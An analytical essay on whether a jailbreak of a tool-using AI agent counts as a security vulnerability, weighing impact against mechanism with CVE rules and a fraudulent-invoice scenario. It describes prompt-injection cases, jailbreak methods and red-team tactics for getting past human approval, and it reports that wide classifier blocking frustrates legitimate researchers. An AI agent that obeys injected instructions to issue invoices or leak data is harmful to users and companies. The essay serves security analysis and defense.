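# Impact or mechanism: when a jailbreak of an AI agent counts as a security vulnerability

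## Jailbreaks, agents with tools, and the meaning of "vulnerability"

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to do something that its training or filters should have made it refuse. When chatbots could only answer in text, the worst result was harmful text, such as weapon instructions, abuse or a forged letter. A jailbreak that only produces text or media seen by the person who asked for it is a content jailbreak. Companies now also build agents, which are models connected to tools that let their output send mail, run code or change records. A jailbreak of an agent can reach other people's money and data, so security teams have to decide whether to treat it as a vulnerability, the kind of flaw that software vendors take reports on, score, number and fix.

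People use two competing criteria to decide whether a jailbreak is a security vulnerability. Under the impact criterion, it is one if and only if it lets an attacker cause a harm that security exists to prevent. Under the mechanism criterion, the answer depends on what the attacker exploited. Its proponents usually call a defect in code or configuration a vulnerability and learned behaviour a safety flaw. Both criteria depend on how refusals work, how agents act and what "vulnerability" already means to the people who maintain vulnerability lists.

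### How a model comes to refuse

A language model learns to refuse requests during training. After its first round of training, on a vast body of text, it will continue almost anything it receives, harmful or harmless. Its developer then trains it further, with examples and feedback that reward declining certain requests, until the model is likely to decline them. This tendency is spread across the model's parameters, and no line of code checks requests against a list of forbidden ones. Refusal also varies between attempts because, as Microsoft notes in its guidance on jailbreaks, a generative model does not always produce the same output from the same input.

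Developers therefore report refusal as a rate. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an account of the safeguards on the GPT-6 Astra model, reports a refusal rate of 91.5% on the company's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI assembled those tests itself, so the rate could well be lower against attacks its staff haven't thought of.

A safeguard classifier backs up the model's trained refusals. It is a separate model that checks requests and outputs and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic builds these classifiers. An earlier system checked the prompt and the answer separately, with a different classifier for each. The newer design checks the answer together with the prompt as the model produces it, because an answer can look harmless without the question. This took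 about 50% more compute than the earlier system, so Anthropic added a lighter first stage that screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a more accurate second stage. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple calculation on numbers the model has already computed while writing its answer.

That system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the earlier system. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break it, and none found a single strategy that drew fully detailed answers to all eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This is a strong result on a narrow test. Expert testers working outside the bounty program did find such universal jailbreaks in an intermediate version, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

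Developers choose where a classifier begins to block. Anthropic's classifiers also block a "safety margin" of benign and low-risk requests so that fewer harmful ones get through, and the company made this margin wider for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. In biology, Anthropic sent the blocked requests to a less capable model and accepted that this would frustrate legitimate researchers. Both companies also monitor use after the fact, which can catch an abuser, but only after the model has answered.

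A jailbreak has to get past whichever of these layers are present. It may put a request in a form that the trained tendency does not cover or that the classifier does not recognise, in one message or over a long conversation. It does not change the model's parameters. It can also make the model perform worse. When Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on hard science questions, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one jailbreak and to 49% under another.

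### From output to action

A model by itself produces only text. To turn it into an agent, a developer gives it a list of tools and a format for requesting them. The model then writes a tool call, which names a tool and fills in the values, such as the customer and amount for a new invoice. Ordinary software around the model reads the call and passes it to the mail server or the accounting system. That system usually doesn't receive the conversation. It checks whether the account making the request has permission for that action.

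The account therefore matters as much as the model. In the CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration, a community-developed catalogue of the kinds of flaw that lead to vulnerabilities), permissions specify which actors may use a resource and what they may do with it. The CWE defines a control sphere as the set of resources and behaviours open to one actor, or to a group under the same restrictions. It defines an attacker as someone who tries to reach resources or behaviours outside their intended control sphere.

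An agent that works through its user's own login has only that user's permissions. An agent with its own account and broader permissions can do things for the user that the user could not do alone. Unless the developer has added a check on who is making the request, the model's refusals may be all that keeps the user within the intended limits.

Agents also read material that their users did not write, which exposes them to prompt injection, a term people often use interchangeably with "jailbreak". Prompt injection means instructions that override the ones an application meant the model to follow. It is direct when the user types them, for instance to make a customer-service bot drop its script, and indirect when they arrive in third-party content such as an email or a web page. A jailbreak, by contrast, overcomes the model's refusal. An email that steers an agent into something it would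 normally refuse does both, while an email that gets it to forward a harmless-looking file is only an injection, because there was no refusal to overcome. Published definitions differ. Microsoft counts indirect prompt injection as one of two families of jailbreak, the other being the "classic" kind, in which an authorised user tries to extend their own powers. CWE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* covers products that build prompts so that the model cannot tell a user's input from the developer's directives, and its guidance warns that a jailbreak or indirect injection may have a different root cause.

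### What counts as a vulnerability

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program maintains the most widely used list of software flaws. Each CVE record is a public entry with a unique number for one vulnerability in a named product. CVE Numbering Authorities, many of them the vendors of the products in question, decide what gets a number.

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), version 4.2.0, in force since 25 August 2026, define a vulnerability in two halves joined by a semicolon. The first is "an instance of one or more weaknesses in a Product that can be exploited", with a negative impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability. The second is "a set of conditions or behaviors" that allows someone to violate a security policy, whether or not the policy is written down. It is unclear whether the second half restates the first or widens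 it. The difference matters for jailbreaks because the first half requires a weakness in a product and one of the listed impacts, while the second requires only behaviour that lets someone violate a policy.

An older CVE definition described a vulnerability as a weakness in "the computational logic (e.g., code)" of software and hardware, and added that mitigation typically involves coding changes. Microsoft's *Definition of a Security Vulnerability* and the US National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerabilities* page both reproduce it. A reader who learned that definition would have some reason to doubt that a model's susceptibility to persuasion counts as a vulnerability. The current CVE definition no longer mentions code. The *Vulnerability* page from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, lists design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems among the possible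 causes, alongside software defects.

Under the current rules, conditions that lead to no security impact should not count as vulnerabilities. Examples of impact include more access for an attacker and less availability for a target. The rules also generally recommend against counting the mere ability to get round a detection technique that is "inherently imperfect", unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. Safeguard classifiers are detection techniques, and Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that no defence is perfectly robust, so much of the dispute over jailbreaks can depend on that recommendation.

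Information security traditionally aims to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for federal information security describes confidentiality as preserving authorised limits on who may see or disclose information, integrity as guarding against its improper modification or destruction, which includes ensuring its authenticity, and availability as timely and reliable access to it. An agent that emails out a customer list harms confidentiality, one that falsifies a ledger harms integrity, and one that deletes the only copy of a database harms both integrity and availability. All three aims concern information and the systems that hold it. A correct answer to a dangerous question does not obviously harm any of them, because it takes nothing from anyone and alters no record.

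Three neighbouring words need separating from "vulnerability":

- A weakness is a condition that could, in some circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. In the CWE catalogue it is a type of mistake, such as mixing trusted and untrusted text in one prompt. The vulnerability is a particular case of it that an attacker can use in a particular product.
- An exploit, in CERT/CC's *Exploits, Malware, and Incidents*, is software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect. A jailbreak fits awkwardly, since it may be a paragraph of plain English, but it plays the same part.
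- An incident is an event. CERT/CC defines it as a violation, or an attempted violation, of a security policy, with or without a vulnerability behind it. The U.S. Code definition includes violations of acceptable use policies, so on that wording a person who coaxes forbidden text out of a chatbot at work might cause an incident even if nobody would call the chatbot vulnerable.

### Acceptance, severity and obligation

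Arguments about jailbreaks often mix up three questions. The first is whether the recipient of a report should accept the finding as a vulnerability. The second is how severe it is, which security teams commonly rate on CVSS, a scale from 0 to 10 for software vulnerabilities. The third is what the vendor owes the finder, its customers and the public once it has accepted the finding.

How severe a jailbreak is and whether it counts as a vulnerability are separate questions. Microsoft argues that a jailbreak, as a technique, should have no severity of its own, and that severity should depend on the consequences of the whole event. On this view, harmful text that only one user sees is a limited incident, and an incident is more severe if it involves automated actions or output that reaches other people. Someone who accepts this could still classify the limited incident as a low-severity vulnerability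 or as no vulnerability at all. OpenAI is working with industry partners on a common rating system for jailbreaks, but findings can likewise be rated without deciding whether they are vulnerabilities.

Whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability is also a separate question from what duties follow. The CVE Program rules advise numbering authorities to assign a number whether or not a fix exists, and the program prescribes no particular disclosure policy. Under those rules, the lack of a patch does not decide whether a jailbreak is accepted as a vulnerability, though people sometimes argue that it rules one out. The lack of a patch may still be a good reason to think that the usual duties fit badly. Those duties centre on coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports privately to those who can fix the flaw and publishes after a fix or an agreed period. CERT/CC says this process usually produces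 a patch and a public advisory or database record, but observes that operators often repair faults in websites and cloud services in place and publish nothing. This matters for jailbreaks because most people use the leading models through a cloud service.

The questions overlap when a finding has no security impact. The CVE rules require some impact for acceptance, so such a finding is rejected before its severity is scored. Findings with some impact differ only in degree, and bounty programs, which pay outsiders for reports, have to set a threshold somewhere.

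### One invoice, four deployments

In one example, a model refuses an open request for a fraudulent invoice, but an attacker finds a wording that gets past the refusal. The invoice bills a company's customer for work nobody did and lists a bank account that the attacker controls. The model, the bypass and the attacker's aim are the same in all four deployments compared here.

1. A chat window with no tools. The attacker types the bypass, and the invoice appears on the attacker's screen. It reaches the customer only if the attacker sends it.
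2. An agent that uses the requester's own mailbox. The attacker types the bypass, and the agent writes the invoice and emails it to the customer from the attacker's address. The attacker could have sent the same message by hand.
3. An agent with a finance account. The attacker works at the company but has no right to issue invoices, while the agent's account does. The attacker types the bypass, and the billing system sends the customer an invoice with a valid number and an entry in the ledger.
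4. The same finance agent, with the bypass in a supplier's email. An employee asks the agent to work through the day's post. One message, from a supplier, contains the bypass, and the agent issues the invoice. The attacker has no login at the company, and the employee never asked for an invoice.

With access to a mailbox, a jailbroken model can act as well as produce text in a chat window. With the finance account, it also has rights that the requester lacks. When the attack arrives in a supplier's email, the attacker is an outsider and the jailbreak is also an indirect prompt injection.

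CERT/CC distinguishes between a vulnerable product and a vulnerable instance of it. For example, a flaw in Windows 10 may require a special configuration, so a particular server running Windows 10 may be unaffected. The same distinction matters for agents, but more parties are involved. After the finance agent has sent its invoice, a finder could report the problem to the developer of the model, which failed to refuse, to the developer of the agent, who added no check on the requester's rights, or to the company that gave the agent's account permission to bill.

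## The case for judging a jailbreak by its impact

Supporters of the impact criterion reach different verdicts on the four invoice deployments, although the model and the bypass are the same in each. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Security protects assets, such as data, money and working systems, and the permissions that govern who may use them.
2. A bypass matters to security only through its effect on those assets and permissions.
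3. The effect depends on the tools and rights that the agent holds.
4. The same bypass can therefore be harmless in one product and a vulnerability in another.

"Harmless" has a narrow sense here. A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison may lead to a death, and supporters of the criterion can agree that the developer should prevent it. But they would assign that job to the safety and abuse teams rather than classify the bypass as a security vulnerability.

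### How well the premises hold

Few people would dispute that security protects assets and permissions, but that doesn't settle whose assets count. When a jailbroken chatbot writes ransomware, nothing in its own systems changes, but the user can then lock other people's files. Microsoft's guidance on jailbreaks lists generating ransomware as a "safety and security" risk and instructions for criminal activity as a "responsible AI" risk, although both outputs may appear only on the requester's screen. It also lists manipulated loan decisions as a responsible AI risk, though a lender might well regard a false decision in its records as a loss of integrity. If supporters of the impact test include harm to anybody's systems, some content jailbreaks will count as vulnerabilities, because capability gain becomes a kind of impact. If they include only harm to the product and its users, the test gives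 clearer answers but excludes some attacks that security teams worry about.

Supporters of judging a bypass by its effects can count possible effects as well as actual ones. A vendor would fix a broken login check before anyone had stolen anything through it, because a way around the check already lets an outsider reach somebody's account. The same reasoning covers a refusal only if the refusal also guards access to something. Microsoft (2026), in an account of flaws in software for building agents, tells defenders that AI models "aren't security boundaries", so they should not rely on a model to keep attackers away from a protected resource. A developer could weaken this premise by promising more of its model. The CVE definition covers violations of a security policy, written or not, and a company that advertises its model's refusal to help with network intrusions has arguably adopted such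 a policy.

The best-supported premise is that a jailbreak's effect depends on the agent's tools and access rights. One of the flaws Microsoft described was in Semantic Kernel, its open-source framework for building agents. A developer had accidentally included a function that saves files to the host computer among the tools offered to the model, and an attacker who injected instructions could use it to take over the machine. Microsoft removed the function from the list, which by its account broke the entire attack chain, and added checks on where files could go. It did not have to retrain the model or teach it to refuse anything. The case involved prompt injection, but a jailbroken model also cannot misuse a tool it cannot call.

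The outcome also depends on where the bypass comes from and on the other controls around the agent. In the third and fourth deployments, the finance agent has the same tools and account, but the attacker is an employee in one and an outsider in the other. The security company Tenable reported a prompt injection in GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant. According to Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, the vendor replied that this was not a security issue because a separate feature, Workspace Trust, should mitigate the attack. A careful supporter would therefore say that the effect depends on the whole deployment.

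Even if all three premises hold, they imply only that a bypass with no effect on assets or permissions is not a vulnerability. The criterion also says that every bypass with such an effect is a vulnerability, which doesn't follow, because the cause might matter too. Microsoft's published definition, for example, requires both a weakness in computational logic and a negative impact. Supporters therefore have to add that anything in a product that lets an attacker reach protected assets is a vulnerability, whatever its cause. The CVE definition provides some support for this, since its second half refers to "conditions or behaviors" without naming a particular cause.

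### Microsoft's 2024 statement

Microsoft has held since its June 2024 guidance that a jailbreak, as a technique, should have no severity of its own. Under that guidance, a company's response depends partly on whether the jailbreak can give someone unauthorised access to content or trigger automated actions.

In the same guidance, Microsoft recommends designing systems on the assumption that any generative model could be susceptible to jailbreaking, and limiting the damage that would follow. It compares a language model to an eager but inexperienced employee who is gullible and can be talked into bending the rules. This advice supports the statement about severity, because if every model can be jailbroken, a company learns little about its risk from one more jailbreak and more from looking at what the model can access.

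Some newer models are much harder to jailbreak than that advice might suggest. In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the security research nonprofit FAR.AI reported running 1,500 attacks against each of four leading models. It built the attacks from more than 60 publicly documented techniques and called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as chemical weapons or cybersecurity. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and about $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, so it infers that finding one for either model would cost more than $14,200.

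A company building an agent should still plan for a successful bypass. FAR.AI used known techniques and counted only broad bypasses, but a fraudster needs just one wording that works for one invoice. Even the strongest models remain vulnerable to prompt injection. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that in tests by the safety company Gray Swan, attackers compromised the most resistant model 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and the least resistant 94.3% of the time.

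The choice of model probably matters more for an agent than for a chatbot. An attacker who wants a company's finance agent to issue a forged invoice has to get past the model the company chose, while someone who only wants the text of the invoice can use whichever model is easiest to jailbreak.

Microsoft has not withdrawn the 2024 statement, and its vulnerability ratings remain consistent with it. Microsoft (2023) had already added AI flaws to its severity classification. In the current version, Microsoft defines prompt injection as injected instructions that lead to "a specific security impact" and rates its severity by that impact. It assesses harmful content separately and gives it no severity rating "at this stage".

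Microsoft has also worked with other companies on rating jailbreak techniques themselves, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a technique should have no severity of its own. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a draft scale from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Microsoft helped found. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* also names Microsoft among the companies drafting a similar scale that Anthropic proposed in June 2026. The two approaches are compatible if the new rating describes what a technique offers attackers in general and the older rule covers what happened in a particular incident. The Forum's draft allows for this, because a technique rated zero still goes to ordinary handling, including standard cybersecurity ratings. The draft was open for comment until 21 December, and the Forum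 advised against relying on it before then.

### Verdicts on the four deployments

The jailbreak in the chat window fails the test because the attacker ends up with the text of an invoice, which anyone could produce in a word processor, and has no more access to the company's accounts than before. The customer may still lose money, but only if the attacker sends the invoice by some other means. Similarly, Microsoft's bounty program for its Copilot assistant typically pays nothing for prompt injection that has no security impact on users other than the attacker.

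The finance agent case meets the impact test when an employee without billing rights types the bypass. The employee could not issue an invoice before the attack, but afterwards the billing system has issued one and recorded it in the ledger. The employee has gained access, and the ledger contains a false record. Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy, in which someone tricks a program into using authority that they lack themselves. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* draws the same comparison for agents that deceive other agents about their permissions, and notes that the confusion arises through natural language instead of system calls. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a similar demonstration, in which a prompt injection got an agent to book a trip for $0 and leak credit card data.

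The finance agent passes even more clearly when the bypass arrives in a supplier's email, because the attacker has no account at the company and never speaks to the agent directly, yet causes it to bill a customer. Microsoft (2025) describes the possible impacts of indirect prompt injection as ranging from theft of the user's data to unintended actions with the user's credentials. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) recounts an attack that extracted data. The security firm Zenity Labs used Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents, to copy the design of an agent built by the consultancy McKinsey. When Zenity Labs sent the copy an email with injected instructions, it replied with customer data. Because the attack was on a replica, it shows that the design was open to attack, but not that anyone stole McKinsey's data.

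Reducing the agent's rights would change the verdict in only one of the two finance cases. If the agent could do no more than the person instructing it, the employee without billing rights would gain nothing from a jailbreak, so it would not count as a vulnerability. The supplier would still gain the rights of the employee who read the post. Limiting an agent to its user's permissions therefore protects the company from that user but does much less to protect the user from outsiders.

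A jailbreak of the agent that uses the requester's own mailbox is harder to judge. The requester gains no new permissions, since they own the account and could have sent the same message by hand. But the agent has acted, and the invoice has reached a customer who may pay it. Under Microsoft's 2024 guidance, a jailbreak is a more severe incident if it can lead to automated actions or to content that others see, and this one does both.

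The answer depends on whether security is meant to protect the customer from a fraudulent message. A supporter who says yes can point out that companies run phishing filters for that purpose. But the customer's mail system worked as designed when it accepted a message from someone entitled to send one, and its owner lost no control over it. On the premises as stated, the jailbreak in this deployment is not a security vulnerability. The attacker committed fraud, but used the agent much as they might use a word processor and an email program. The jailbreak would count as a vulnerability only if impact included deceiving people outside the product. Even then, a single invoice that the attacker could have written in ten minutes is weak evidence of a security flaw. The case would be stronger if the jailbroken agent could research and write thousands of convincing invoices that the attacker could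 not have produced alone.

### Deciding on acceptance and rating severity

A vendor can use impact to decide whether to accept a finding, or to rate how serious an accepted finding is. Microsoft's 2024 statement uses impact only to rate seriousness, so the statement alone is not enough to show that a chat-window jailbreak isn't a vulnerability.

Whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability under this criterion doesn't depend on how much harm it could do. Suppose a meeting invitation contains instructions that make an assistant decline its user's lunch appointment. An outsider has changed a record without permission, so the finding qualifies, with very low severity. If a chatbot instead gives its user detailed instructions for making a nerve agent, the result could be catastrophic, yet on the narrow reading of security the finding doesn't qualify, because the user has gained no access to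 anyone's systems. Supporters of the criterion have to accept both results. Many people won't, which is one reason to keep a serious process for content jailbreaks alongside the one for vulnerabilities.

Vendors record many minor flaws, so critics are right to object when a jailbreak must cause serious harm before anyone records it. A vendor that rejects the lunch appointment because the harm is minor is using a severity threshold as an acceptance test. The CVE Program's rules require a security impact but set no minimum size for it, and they advise numbering authorities to lean towards assigning a number when an honest effort leaves the matter unclear. The objection doesn't apply to findings with no security impact at all, because vendors conventionally reject those too.

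### Latent flaws

A more damaging objection is that the same bypass can become a vulnerability later, when the model is connected to other systems. Suppose a tester finds the invoice wording in the chat window in March, and the vendor closes the report because the only result is text. In June a company connects the same model to its billing system. The wording still works and can now be used to commit fraud, but the company has no record of it. If finders learn that such reports are closed without action, they may stop sending them, and then the vendor will have no record either.

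A system prompt is the set of hidden instructions that a developer gives a model. Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's systems to find their weaknesses, says that leaking these instructions in a single-turn chat is mostly a reputational problem. In an agent, the same leak can reveal tool names and the rules for when a human must approve an action. Many of the red team's highest-impact attacks relied on such details, which it often got just by asking.

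Yet under Microsoft's current classification, extracting a system prompt is not a vulnerability. The security company TecnetOne describes how the engineer John Russell reported four issues in Copilot, including exposure of the system prompt, and Microsoft dismissed them as outside its criteria. That decision fits the impact criterion, but it means a kind of finding that Microsoft's own red team has used in more serious attacks goes unrecorded.

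Small flaws can combine as well. CPO Magazine's *“SearchLeak” Copilot Vulnerability Chain* describes three Copilot flaws that were not especially concerning separately but together allowed data theft. Microsoft rated the chain critical, gave it a CVE number and issued a patch. Someone who had found only one of the three flaws would have been able to show much less impact.

Supporters can reply that ordinary software flaws change status too. The CVE rules let numbering authorities treat changes over time as creating new vulnerabilities, and give the example of encryption methods that became insecure as computers grew faster. That doesn't mean those methods were vulnerable all along in every product. By the same reasoning, connecting a model to a billing system creates a new product, which its builder should test. But the builder may not know what to test for, whereas the model's developer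 had the jailbreak's wording in March and discarded it.

Microsoft's severity rules for Windows offer a partial remedy. If an attacker can combine a vulnerability with intended behaviour to produce a more serious kind of attack, Microsoft rates the vulnerability as that kind. A vendor could likewise judge a jailbreak by the tools that customers normally attach to the model. But the Windows rule applies only to something that already counts as a vulnerability, and a bypass that produces only text does not yet count as one.

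The objection works against a vendor that applies the criterion only to the product as it stood on the day of the report. It is weaker if the vendor also considers the deployments it sells or should expect. A vendor that markets its model for running business software has little excuse for judging a bypass as though the model could only chat. For the remaining cases, the vendor could keep rejected bypasses and retest them when it adds a tool. That would answer most of the objection, though a rejected finding would then differ little from one accepted at very low severity.

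### Unseen deployments and the burden of proof

Developers often sell access to a model without knowing what their customers connect to it. A developer that receives a report about the invoice bypass may not know that one customer's agent can issue invoices. The impact criterion then seems to depend on facts the person judging the report does not have.

The CVE rules address a similar problem with shared software components. When a product is vulnerable because it uses another product's functionality, numbering authorities give each vulnerable implementation its own CVE number if there is a secure way to use that functionality, and a single number to all of them if there isn't. Applied to a jailbreak, this rule would make the builder of the finance agent responsible if the builder could have used the model safely, for example by checking the requester's rights before issuing an invoice. If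 no builder could have used the model safely for that task, the flaw would belong to the model. Authorities should assign separate numbers when this is uncertain, so the builders of agents would be responsible in doubtful cases.

This answers the objection in principle, because it leaves the judgement to builders, who have the information to make it. But they may not do so. Resilient Cyber points out that CVSS scores also need adjusting to each organisation's circumstances and expects that most organisations won't do the same work for jailbreaks. A model developer can also help builders whose deployments it cannot see by telling them about a bypass. When the security company Aim found EchoLeak, a flaw that Microsoft worked on for months, Aim held back its research until the fix was complete. Fortune (2025) quotes Aim's hope that other vendors with similar flaws "will wake up" once it published,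 and its concern that EchoLeak could apply to other companies' agents.

The criterion also puts a burden on researchers, who may have to show what a reported bypass could do. For the finance agent, the most convincing proof is a fraudulent invoice, which an outsider cannot lawfully send. Zenity built a replica instead, but not every researcher can do that, and a vendor can always say that the real deployment differs. When Tenable reported a problem in GitHub Copilot Chat, the vendor replied about another feature. Such arguments favour the vendor because it knows its own controls better than outsiders do.

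Much of this burden comes from the way vendors run their programs. A bypass meets the criterion if it lets an attacker cause harm, even if nobody has done so. A researcher could show in a test account that the bypass works and cite the permissions that the vendor's documentation gives the agent. It would then be fair to expect the vendor to explain which control stops the attack and show that it does. Vendors that demand a finished attack are applying a stricter test than the impact argument supports, and they will probably miss real flaws.

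### The missing permission check

In the third deployment, an employee without billing rights gets the finance agent to issue an invoice. A critic can accept that there is a vulnerability here but deny that it is the jailbreak. The defect may be that neither the agent nor the billing system checked whether the employee was allowed to issue invoices. Microsoft's 2026 account of Semantic Kernel supports this reading. Microsoft writes that the model was "behaving exactly as designed" in turning language into tool calls, and places the vulnerability in the framework and tools that trusted the result. It says developers should treat any value the model can influence as if an attacker had supplied it.

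Comparing two possible fixes strengthens the critic's point. If the model's developer blocks the wording the employee used, the employee can look for another. Once the agent's developer adds the missing check, however, no wording will get this employee an invoice, however badly the model behaves. By this comparison, the flaw in the third deployment belongs to the agent, and the jailbreak is one way of exploiting it. A supporter of the impact criterion can accept this, because the report still describes a vulnerability in the finance agent as a product and the vendor still has to act on it. But the supporter cannot use this deployment to show that the bypass itself is the flaw.

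The fourth deployment is harder for the critic. The employee who asks the agent to work through the day's post may be entitled to issue invoices, so a check on their rights would pass. The billing system receives an ordinary request from an authorised agent acting for an authorised employee. The problem is that the supplier's email, not the employee, prompted this invoice, and the billing system cannot detect that.

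The company could have the employee approve each invoice before the agent issues it. This would help, but Microsoft's red team found in a year of tests that getting past human approval was the failure it could exploit most consistently. Sometimes it wore people down with repeated requests, and sometimes it split an action into steps that each looked too minor to need review. The company could also forbid the agent to issue any invoice after reading outside email. That would stop the attack, but it would also prevent the agent from doing much of the work the company bought it for.

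## The case for judging a jailbreak by its mechanism

The critic who blames the missing permission check is asking what the attacker exploited. Under the mechanism criterion, the answer determines whether a jailbreak counts as a security vulnerability. People who apply the criterion reach opposite conclusions because there are two versions of it.

The two versions of this case agree only that consequences don't determine whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability. One version excludes all jailbreaks. Its supporters say a jailbreak is a safety flaw because it exploits learned behaviour, with no faulty line of code, no exact specification that the model broke and no complete patch. The other version counts every jailbreak as a vulnerability. Its supporters say a vendor that trains a model to refuse, or puts a classifier in front of it, has deployed a control, and anyone who gets past that control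 has found a vulnerability.

### NVIDIA's case for leaving models out

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues in detail that the way jailbreaks work excludes them as vulnerabilities in the model. A model is a file of numbers that other software loads and runs. According to NVIDIA, most proposals to give a model a CVE number describe one of three things: a flaw in the surrounding software, tampering in the supply chain, or a statistical behaviour of the model, such as memorising its training data. NVIDIA puts jailbreaks in the third group. When one works, the model has applied its parameters as trained, and the application has failed to detect or limit a hostile input.

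NVIDIA proposes asking whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is particular to that model, so that a CVE number would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both questions is almost always no, because CVEs exist to track "discrete, fixable weaknesses" and all models are open to these attacks.

The first answer depends on what "intended function" means. If it means producing whatever the parameters produce, no model can fail. But a program with a memory error also carries out its instructions as written, and people call the error a flaw because the developer meant something else. If the intended function includes refusing to forge invoices, a model jailbroken into forging one has failed. Whether that failure violated a security property is a question about impact.

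NVIDIA also allows an exception that weakens the distinction between code and learned behaviour. An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding malicious examples to the training data, so that the model misbehaves whenever it meets a hidden trigger. This behaviour is also learned, and no line of code is wrong, yet NVIDIA accepts that a deliberately backdoored model may deserve a CVE number because the poisoned file is discrete and trackable. So NVIDIA can't exclude jailbreaks just because they involve learned behaviour, and has to argue that they are too diffuse to specify or fix.

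The argument is also narrower than its title suggests. NVIDIA would assign any CVE number to the application around the model, and most people use the leading models through a service whose operator trained the model, runs the classifiers and controls the accounts. A jailbreak of that service is a failure to "detect or bound" hostile input in an application. Under NVIDIA's reasoning, the service could therefore have a vulnerability even if the model's parameter file does not.

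### Refusal without an exact specification

A tester can check the finance agent's permissions against a clear rule: an employee without billing rights must not be able to issue an invoice. Rules for refusal are rarely so clear. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) gives the example of a request to explain how people break the encryption that banks use. The request could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief, and the context may not show which.

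This vagueness also limits what anyone can prove about a model. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) derives an upper bound on vulnerability, *V* ≤ 1 − *R*, where *V* is the expected impact of an attack and *R* measures how robust the model's decisions are. The bound holds only if the altered input stays within a fixed distance of the original. It doesn't cover jailbreaks, which may rewrite the whole request, and the paper offers an estimate fitted to data instead.

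But some violations are clear without a careful definition, such as a company billing a customer for work that nobody did. Ordinary security policies also have unclear boundaries, and the CVE definition accepts violations of policies that nobody wrote down. The missing specification is a good reason to reject findings only when they are borderline, such as when a model answers a question it might reasonably have refused.

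### Infinitely many jailbreaks

Google's bounty team made the claim about patches in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (2024). The team said it left jailbreaks out of the program partly because any model may have "an infinite number of possible jailbreaks", so fully mitigating them may be infeasible. It also argued from impact, since jailbreaks typically affect only the user's own session. Its third reason was that the program pays the first person to report a bug, and staff find it hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. Google added that jailbreaks do real harm and that it keeps working on defences. SecurityWeek reports that Google's later AI bounty program still excludes them.

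Infinitely many working inputs may all exploit the same weakness. Anyone can turn one jailbreak into infinitely many by adding irrelevant sentences, and a single flaw in a web form also has infinitely many inputs that exploit it. A vendor needs to know how many different weaknesses the inputs exploit and how many of them one repair would close.

Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, tries to prove that no repair will ever be complete. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May 2026, and NIST announced it as proof that no fixed set of guardrails holds against every adversarial prompt. Vassilev adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which states that a finite set of mathematical rules cannot prove every true mathematical statement. He first assumes an ideal system with unlimited computing power that accepts prompts of any length, and he treats its guardrails as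 a checker that verifies proofs. The proof then runs as follows:

1. A policy blocks infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt with harmless text.
2. Choose a number *n*. For a blocked prompt *x*, let *T* be the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits". Only finitely many programs are that short, and each outputs at most one prompt, so *T* is true for infinitely many blocked prompts.
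3. Suppose the checker could verify a proof of *T* for one of them. A program could then search through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, stop at the first proof that the checker accepts, and output the prompt concerned.
4. That search program needs only about log₂ *n* bits to store *n*, plus a fixed amount for everything else. If *n* is large, the program is shorter than *n* bits and still outputs *x*, which contradicts *T*.
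5. So the checker can never verify *T* for any blocked prompt, although *T* is often true.

These steps do not support Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The statement that the checker cannot verify is about the length of the programs that output a prompt, not about whether the prompt is harmful or whether the guardrail blocks it. For example, a policy that blocks every prompt containing the word "invoice" blocks infinitely many prompts, so the theorem applies to it, yet one line of code enforces it without error. The theorem can therefore hold even when no prompt evades the policy.

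The second main theorem covers real models, which accept only prompts up to a certain length. The number of possible prompts is therefore finite, and a guardrail could in principle contain a verdict on each. Vassilev is surely right that no organisation could ever work through them all, but that is a limit on resources and does not follow from Gödel's work.

His informal argument is more persuasive. Guardrails follow a finite set of rules, but people can express the same intention in a vast number of ways, and attackers keep finding ones the rules don't cover. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by proving that no continuous "wrapper" defence placed around a model can eliminate all failures while preserving the model's usefulness. The proof requires both conditions, but a classifier that either blocks a prompt or lets it through is not obviously continuous, and developers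 give up some usefulness whenever they block harmless requests as a precaution.

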